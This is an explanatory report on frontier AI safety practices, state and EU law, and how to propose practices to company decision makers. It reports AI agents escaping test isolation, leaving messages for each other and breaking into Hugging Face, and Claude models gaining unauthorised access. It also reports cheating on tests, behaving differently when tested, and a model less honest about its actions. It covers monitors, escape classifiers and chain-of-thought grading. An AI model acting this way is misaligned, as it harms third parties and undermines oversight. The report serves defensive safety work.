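# Safety practices that frontier AI companies could be persuaded to adopt, and how to put them to decision makers

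## Who decides on safety inside an AI company, and what is still voluntary

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the few. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate other programs, and its developer learns how well it does each mainly by testing it. Safety practices are the steps a developer repeatedly takes to keep its models from causing serious harm. The law requires some of these practices, but most are still voluntary, so what a company does depends a good deal on what others can persuade it to do.

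California has a narrower, legal definition. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the full text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer counts as "large", and takes on most of the duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control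 of its developer or user.

### Why a company's internal choices matter

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) notes that developing a high-risk system can lead to harm without the system ever reaching a customer, if it leaks, if someone steals it, or if it causes damage while the company uses it internally.

Outsiders see very little of how an AI company guards against misuse, theft, and models that act against its intentions. In misuse, the most familiar of these dangers, someone outside the company uses the model to plan an attack. How far they get depends on what the company tested for before release, which requests it trained the model to refuse, and whether anyone watches accounts for abuse. A thief needs only the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model and can strip out its safeguards,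 so it matters how many employees can reach the files and what happens when one of them tries to move a copy. A model might also act against its developer's intentions, for instance by getting around the monitoring while it works on the company's own code. Managers decide what permissions the model has and who reads the logs.

### Practices, commitments and frameworks

A practice is something a company does, such as testing every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon before staff may use it. A public promise to run those tests is a commitment. A safety framework is a published policy that links the test results to precautions. For example, if a model scores above a set threshold, the company moves the weights to a more secure system and has the public version refuse certain questions.

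A company may follow a practice it never promised, and can then drop it without anyone outside noticing. It may also promise more than it does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but that it got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The shortfall was small, but outsiders learned of it only because SecureBio disclosed it.

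### How the search for practices began

People had proposed safety measures for AI companies for years before the question took its present form in 2023, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*. His suggestions included alignment research, strong security, and preparing boards, staff and investors for decisions that would cost the company money. He wanted companies to do this while still succeeding commercially, which limits the list to measures they can afford.

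In April 2023, *Ideas for AI labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) collected Karnofsky's post and dozens of other works in a reading list, under headings such as coordination, transparency, publication practices and governance structure. Stein-Perlman called a survey of expert opinion by Schuett and colleagues the best collection; it has 100 ideas. He said his own list was mostly for AI strategy researchers, and company leaders could not have adopted it as it stood. When one reader objected that busy people would rather open three or four short pieces than a comprehensive list, he agreed that a short list would be useful too.

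The British government came closer to that reader in October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Its document set out nine processes:

- responsible capability scaling, meaning precautions fixed in advance for each level of risk
- model evaluations and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults)
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including for model weights
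- a channel through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controls and audits of training data

Many leading companies had already committed to six of these in July 2023. The government called the document a "potential menu" and did not require any combination of the items on it. It also did not rank them by importance or estimate how much risk each would remove or what each would cost. The lists also differed on what was worth including. Watermarking, a way of marking AI-generated content, is among the British nine, but Stein-Perlman wrote that he was not excited about it.

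### Who decides what

A recommendation has to reach someone with the authority to approve it. Two published documents show how companies have divided that authority at the top.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigned a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders to review test results and safeguards and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designated, made the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee could call for reports, and the board could reverse a decision. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* named a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided with the chief executive whether testing and safeguards were good enough to go ahead. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of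 Anthropic's directors. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval.

Under OpenAI's version, the safety group only advised, while Anthropic's gave an officer with a safety mandate a share in the decision. Someone with a proposal about release testing would have needed the chief executive's agreement at either company, but at Anthropic a second person also had the authority to agree. Companies rewrite these documents, so anyone preparing a recommendation should work from the current text. SB 53 makes that easier by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification.

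Much of what a practice needs never gets as far as the chief executive. Titles differ between companies, but the powers usually lie roughly like this:

- Research leads allocate computing power and researchers' time. A practice that takes a tenth of a training cluster for a week is their decision first, whatever the published policy promises.
- The head of security controls who can reach the weights, and can often tighten access without asking the board.
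- Product leads own the launch date. They feel the cost of any test that takes longer than planned.
- Lawyers rarely choose a practice, but they can narrow or stop a public promise about it. They have more reason to do so now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework.
- The board and its safety committee matter most for structural requests, such as an audit function that reports past the chief executive, and for decisions that pit safety against revenue.

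State law has begun to regulate this arrangement. Under SB 53, a large developer must run an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on catastrophic risk. It must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. An earlier official text of Illinois's law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further and requires an outside auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior people to carry out its duties and given them real power.

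### What the law already requires

A practice that the law already requires needs compliance work rather than persuasion. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Standing | Outside check on safety | Reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Optional; the company discloses how far it used one | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
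| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, later amended; in force from 1 January 2027 | Optional; the company discloses whether it used one | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Yearly independent audit of compliance | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties in force since August 2025 | Recommended | Depends on severity, under the Code of Practice |
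| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | – |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier safety law in the United States. The act requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, including risk thresholds, protection of unreleased weights, outside assessment, internal governance and the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides what the framework says about each matter. If it then fails to follow the framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue.

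This gives persuaders an unusual opportunity, because a practice becomes legally enforceable once a company agrees to write it into its framework. The obligation is weak, since the company can later remove the practice if it publishes a reason. The fine is also small. For a company at the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the largest companies. A false statement about compliance is a separate violation unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith, and this probably worries lawyers more than the size of the fine does.

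SB 53 also leaves gaps that companies could be persuaded to fill by promptly reporting thefts of model weights and publishing reports on internal models. Theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company whose best model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service would have no duty under this heading to tell the state if nobody had yet been hurt. The act requires a public report on a new model only when the company makes the model available to others. For a model that stays inside the company, it requires only that the company's framework cover internal use and that the company send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months.

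New York and Illinois follow the same template. The Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the date the New York law takes effect.

The main novelty in Illinois's law is the audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and skipping the audit counts as a violation. California had considered a similar requirement, but a California State Assembly committee analysis records that SB 53 lost its independent audits, due to start in 2030, as its sponsors narrowed the bill to meet opposition. The Illinois auditor checks whether the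 company has complied with the act and whether its controls work, but the audit duty doesn't require anyone from outside to test a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes, therefore seems too generous in treating the duty as mandatory third-party evaluation. NPR was still reporting this autumn that no law mandated outside evaluation, and companies will still have to be persuaded to accept such testing after 2028.

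European law is broader in scope. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies may sign a Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply. CSIS notes that the EU sets a lower computing threshold than the American states do and can designate smaller models directly. The EU's list of risks includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A company that sells in Europe therefore already owes its regulator some form of risk assessment, but the company still largely decides how deep the tests go and who runs them.

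The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which NPR took as a signal that no regulation was coming for now. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, test their models before release. Courts cannot enforce any of these commitments, but people trying to persuade a company can press it to do what it agreed to.

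Legislators have mostly written existing company practices into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes much of SB 53 as codifying practices that major companies already claim to follow, and according to the act's findings, developers have made published frameworks an industry best practice. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. If that continues, a practice that two or three companies adopt voluntarily has a fair chance of becoming mandatory for the rest a few years later. SB 53 already requires each large developer to describe how it takes "industry-consensus best practices" into account.

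Congress could still change all this. By 2 December 2026 it had passed no comprehensive AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The administration has so far tried to override state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. The original bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses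 of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that this version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

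## Candidate practices in security, testing and the running of models

State laws let each company decide what its safety framework contains, so anyone who wants a particular precaution included has to name it. Stein-Perlman, who compiled the 2023 reading list, later wrote AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, a list of actions for companies. It starts with securing model weights and code. It then covers controlling models that might scheme (behave safely while quietly undermining safety measures), preventing misuse, getting outside review of risk assessments, planning for AI that could replace top scientists, and sharing safety research. The remaining items are briefing policymakers, letting staff speak, talking frankly about extreme risks, and deciding in advance what precautions to take for each warning sign.

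He chose actions that he thinks a responsible company should take even if its rivals don't, because the added safety is worth the lost competitiveness. From a company he trusted less, he would ask mainly for transparency. He gives few arguments for the items, and he is unsure whether misuse prevention and outside review are worthwhile. Outside review may change little if only one company does it. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into real computer systems. The companies' accounts of what went wrong provide some of the evidence missing from his list, and a few figures on cost.

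### Securing the weights

Two ordinary controls make a model's weights harder to copy. An upload limit caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which works because the files are so large. If a model fills one terabyte and the machines can send out ten gigabytes a day, a full copy takes 100 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Multiparty access requires a second person to approve each request to read or move the weights.

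The head of security could start next week by listing every account that can access the files, including automated ones, closing those nobody needs and naming second approvers for the rest. Researchers would sometimes have to wait for an approval, which is probably the main drawback.

Anthropic made a much bigger change in early April 2026, when it put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work.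 If the engineers stayed for two months, they contributed 25 engineer-years, only part of which went to protecting weights. The post doesn't give the number of accounts that still have access, and an outsider could reasonably ask for it.

These measures would not necessarily stop a major intelligence service. Stein-Perlman uses "extreme security" for protection that can withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. He considers it costly and not yet necessary, so he asks companies for "extreme security optionality", the ability to put it in place quickly, for example within three months. Doing so must also stay within set limits, for example $10 billion to implement, another $10 billion a year, and a 75 percent slowdown in research, which would make a three-month project take a year.

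The figures are upper limits, not forecasts, and he doesn't show how he arrived at them. They are meant to rule out plans that work only if the company more or less stops doing research.

He wants the option ready before AI can massively speed up AI research, since a stolen model could then help the thief build better ones. He thought such AI could plausibly appear as early as 2027, so his deadline is the end of 2026, and he judged that companies were not on track. He would begin with the data centres, because physical work takes time and AI can later help with software. The first request is therefore to ask whoever manages construction which sites now being built could meet the standard and which features can't be added later.

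A company might prefer to promise that it won't create a very dangerous model until it can protect the model's weights. Stein-Perlman accepts the logic but doubts that the promise would work in practice, because a company that had not prepared would have to either proceed unsafely or pause while less scrupulous rivals continued.

His own plan also has a gap, since it covers weights and code but not necessarily research secrets. Guarding those would keep staff from talking to people outside the company. But if a researcher found a way to train a leading model at a tiny fraction of today's cost, that method would be worth more to a thief than the weights and code.

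METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found weight security in 11 of 12 published company policies in December 2025, all but that of the Korean company Naver. But a company can promise to protect weights without limiting how many people may copy them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* makes preventing theft a public goal, and OpenAI reduced standing privileges in its research systems in the summer of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves organisational security out of its overview of how its members reduce risk, so anyone arguing for upload limits will need to find an industry standard elsewhere.

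### Testing a model before staff use it

Employees often use a new model before any customer does. A model that helps build its successors needs access to computing power and weights, and Stein-Perlman quotes the view that a large fraction of AI risk may come from this kind of use. Tests run only before public release come too late to prevent harm from earlier use inside the company.

Under the stricter practice, the evaluation team gets each new model first, and nobody else may use it until a named person has approved the results. The team tests the most capable version it can produce, with refusals switched off, tools attached and plenty of time to work. The public version might refuse to answer a question about pathogens, which would tell testers little about what someone who stole the weights could get from the model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company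 let some models reason for far longer in cybersecurity tests than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability.

METR found that nine of the 12 policies included a timetable for evaluations and seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities. The policies of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia included neither. The count is a year old and covers what companies wrote, so it may understate or overstate what they now do.

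OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that the company requires before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The May 2026 version of its formal policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was narrower. It covers the models that California and the EU regulate, and applies its risk assessment to models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally". An adviser could ask OpenAI to add the November rule to the framework, if it has not already done so. This would take little extra work if the company follows the rule anyway, and California could then enforce it.

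Testing a model before staff use it doesn't catch every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff with limited access to a long-running model saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that gradual deployment is valuable, which is a fair argument against keeping a model from staff until every test is perfect. A company could still run a basic round of tests first, then give access to a small group of monitored users.

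Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, sometimes worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how someone would grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Those that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. On this evidence, test scores are more useful for comparing two models than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

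OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

The main drawback of testing earlier is delay, and product leads will want to know how long it will be. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases but doesn't say by how many days.

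### Isolating test environments

To measure a model's full capabilities, testers have to switch off some of the safeguards that normally restrain it. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult cybersecurity test, on several models, mainly an internal research model similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out tasks by operating other software. OpenAI intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

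According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also left messages for one another there and shared what they found. From 10 July, while looking for solutions to the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI linked it to the intrusion the next day.

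OpenAI could have caught its agents' behaviour sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several missed warnings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote a 91-page outside analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and June therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements.

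OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside evaluator's test environment was open to the internet by mistake, although the instructions said it wasn't, so the models did not need to break out. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further case from its own testing. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

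Both companies responded by adding layers of protection. OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access, in virtual machines on clusters that it has cut off from the internet, and it has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to get out. It is also building tools to halt whole classes of tests at once. Anthropic paused outside cyber testing, moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and installed a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. For a test team, most of these amount to a routine that it could start with its next run:

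- Confirm before every evaluation that the environment connects only to the model's own interface, and keep the access keys outside it.
- Have the model look for a way out first, offline and under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it finds one.
- Check that each task has a solution.
- State the limits as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
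- Run a monitor that knows the permitted scope and ends the exercise if the model leaves it.

The evidence for checking that test tasks can be solved is fairly good. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Difficulty alone might explain part of the gap, since agents also work longest on the hardest tasks.

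To test a related idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The version before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Another AI model simulated all the systems under attack, so the result shows that training on faulty environments can produce this behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents.

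Test teams could also leave the model's ordinary instructions in place. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. The company ran this experiment itself, after the event. If the result holds, testers could keep the instructions about staying in bounds and remove only the classifiers that block cyber work, but they would need to check that the model still showed its full ability.

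Rebuilding interrupted training at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments, as Help Net Security reported. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These delays include time spent on hurried repairs, so a company that isolates its tests before an incident should lose less time. Other developers haven't had the same public prompting to isolate their tests, and METR did not include the practice among the nine elements it compared across company policies.

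### Recording and reviewing what agents do

In September a model in training at OpenAI again reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Monitors detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. In July, the monitors that OpenAI used on much of its other internal work were not running on the test.

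The company records each agent's reasoning and actions, and a person or an automated system reviews the record in time to act on any problems. This guards against unauthorised actions by models used inside the company and lets investigators reconstruct incidents.

People can't read everything, so OpenAI reviews in layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes automated screening that uses few resources, followed by more intensive investigation of whatever raises concern. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This default matters because uncertainty led to no action in May.

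OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much inference computing (the computing used to run a model) as the use being monitored. A company that monitored half of its internal use would therefore need about 10 percent more overall. Monitoring also requires people on call at night. This burden is moderate compared with halting a training run, but research leads will notice it every day.

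OpenAI replayed the July incident with its newer monitors and found that they would have alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, which should make the replay an easier test to pass. The September detection is better evidence because it happened live, although it is one case and also comes from the company.

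Reviewers can fail even when the monitoring software works. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and so kept using the environments longer than they should have. At OpenAI, the team that noticed the messages in May had the right information, but it led to no action. A recommendation to keep logs should therefore specify who reads the alerts, who can stop a run without asking permission, and who may restart it. A company could assign these three roles next week, well before it finishes the software.

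By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents and applies real-time controls to the riskiest training and tests. Before July, Anthropic reviewed only a sample of most evaluation transcripts.

With companies that have published less, an adviser can point to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent the least access it needs, keeping its work auditable and being able to interrupt it. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, so the adviser can often cite a colleague of the person they are trying to convince. The contributors also conclude that existing methods could have prevented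 many recent incidents, which fits what OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own incidents.

### Keeping graders away from the model's reasoning

Much of this monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Several of OpenAI's agents wrote in theirs that they were probably attacking a system outside the task. This text is useful for monitoring only as long as training doesn't teach the model to write something more acceptable instead.

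In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader is given only the result, training doesn't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look good. If the grader is also given the reasoning, the model may lose points for writing down a plan to cheat, and training may then stop it from writing down such plans without stopping the cheating.

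In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations warned in a joint paper that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is fragile. They asked developers to consider how their training decisions might damage it.

The two companies that have since reported most about their training both try to keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning, but in both cases graders have seen it by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that this had happened in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Its stated policy was still to aim to avoid such grading, which is weaker than a promise to avoid it. Anthropic found the same problem in a fraction of its runs and traced it to several misconfigurations.

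The fix is mostly careful engineering. The engineers who maintain the training code remove the reasoning from each attempt before it goes to the grader, and add an automatic check that stops the run if any reasoning gets through. The company then reports any lapse when it publishes its test results for the model. This should need little computing. Cleaning up a messy system takes more work. Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for roughly a month in April and rebuilt the code around them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks.

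Another, less obvious drawback is that researchers must not penalise a model for planning to cheat, even when they can read the plan and are tempted to correct the behaviour that way. The temptation has grown since July, because OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. Such a grader can work from the model's actions alone, so the two policies are compatible, but anyone advising OpenAI should ask what text the new graders receive. Anthropic met the same problem when it put its escape classifier into training environments, and it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

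Researchers can still use what they read to make decisions. OpenAI tracks warning flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. In November it said that it also measures how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, during training and before deployment. If the company published those measurements for each model, outsiders could use them to check whether the policy is working.

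| Practice | Harm it addresses | Cost | Adoption in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload limits and multiparty access to weights | Theft of the model by outsiders or staff | Waiting for approvals; Anthropic's wider security drive took about 150 engineers | Weight security in 11 of 12 policies (December 2025); Anthropic and OpenAI have cut standing access |
| Readiness for extreme security within about three months | Theft by the most capable states | Ceilings of $10 billion, then $10 billion a year, and a 75 percent research slowdown | Companies not on track when Stein-Perlman proposed it |
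| Capability evaluations before internal use, on the most capable version | Harm before release; underestimating a model | Delay before staff can use the model; no published figure | OpenAI requires a review at each stage; full-capability testing in 7 of 12 policies (December 2025) |
| Isolated test environments | Models under test reaching real systems | Two weeks without some training at OpenAI, several at Anthropic, plus engineering | OpenAI and Anthropic, both rebuilt after July |
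| Records and review of internal agents | Unauthorised actions by models inside the company | About 20 percent of the computing monitored, plus staff on call | OpenAI for all internal tool use; Anthropic for most internal agents |
| Graders that don't see the reasoning | Loss of the evidence that monitors rely on | Little computing; a month's freeze at Anthropic for a wider clean-up | Stated aim at OpenAI and Anthropic; both have had accidental lapses |

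## Candidate practices in governance, disclosure and staff protection

A warning does little good unless it reaches someone who has to act on it, as OpenAI's missed warning of May 2026 showed. The practices in the table determine who hears about a danger and what that person has to decide. They need little computing power, but they require managers and lawyers to give up some control over what information leaves the company and who can delay a launch.

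| Practice | Output and author | When | Readers | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of a risk report | The safety team assesses the danger a model poses; outsiders publish a critique | Before release or wide internal use | Chief executive, board, public | Whether to release, and with which safeguards |
| Incident notice | Security staff describe what the model did and which safeguard failed | Within 72 hours, then updates | Affected organisations, other developers, government | Whether others halt or repair similar work |
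| Safety sign-off | A named person outside the product team approves or refuses in writing | Before each internal or public launch | Chief executive; the board if anyone overrules it | The launch date |
| Internal audit | Auditors report whether teams follow the company's own rules | Every quarter | The board's safety committee | Staffing, budgets, repairs |
| Staff channel and fair contracts | Lawyers publish the channel's rules and strike out gag clauses | Once, then a quarterly count of concerns | Staff, board | Whether directors act on a warning |
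| Pause plan | Research and security leads list triggers, powers and restart conditions | Before training starts, with a yearly drill | On-call staff, chief executive | Whether to stop, and when to resume |
| Shared safety methods | Researchers write up tests, fixes and failures | After each major release or incident | Other developers | Which safeguards they adopt |

The deadlines are proposals. The 72 hours for incidents matches the New York and Illinois laws.

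### Risk reports and the outsiders who check them

A risk report is a company's written assessment of the risk its models pose, with supporting evidence. METR has published three reviews of such reports by Anthropic. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same risk in a newer model. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether that model could automate dangerous research.

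| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
| Private material METR saw | Unredacted drafts, Anthropic's internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | A supplement with an internal review, monitoring results and the questions of a staff survey, plus the March material |
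| Length of review | About ten weeks | About three weeks | About seven weeks |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Check for confidential information | The same check, plus a general veto | The same check, plus a general veto |
| METR's verdict | Agrees that the risk is low | Agrees that it is very low but not negligible; finds several supporting claims weak | Agrees that it is very low; finds the report's evidence inadequate |

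In 2025 Anthropic examined nine routes to catastrophe, including a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR disagreed mainly with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its intentions during complex tasks. METR thought a simple bad habit might never appear in the model's written reasoning.

METR also asked to interview staff who had not seen Anthropic's written answers, to check those answers against what employees believed. It had completed one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models. A review on these terms can catch honest mistakes and weak arguments, but it would probably miss deliberate concealment.

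By March METR's main worry was that Opus 4.6 could recognise when someone was testing it, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR also counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not run or checked the two models in the same way. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that nobody had on the day of release.

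In May, the weak point was the argument itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a thousand. METR added that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still set its direction. METR writes in its summary (2026) of its original review that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Its own tests of the model and months of public use persuaded it to accept the conclusion.

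All three reviews came out after the models they covered, so none could have changed the release decisions. An adviser should ask for the review to start during testing and finish before the launch meeting. Product leads will object to the wait, and the adviser can cite the three weeks in March as a realistic estimate of its length. The adviser should also ask the company to limit its control over publication to removing confidential passages. METR also wants this limit, and describes the veto as a feature of the pilot stage.

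Who commissions the review also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so. If the trust requested a review of every report, management could not skip the review of an awkward one. In closer arrangements, evaluators work inside the company for a period.

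### Safety cases that start before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep it current until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly start once a model exists, and amount to an argument that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that crash-free test flights are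 only part of the evidence.

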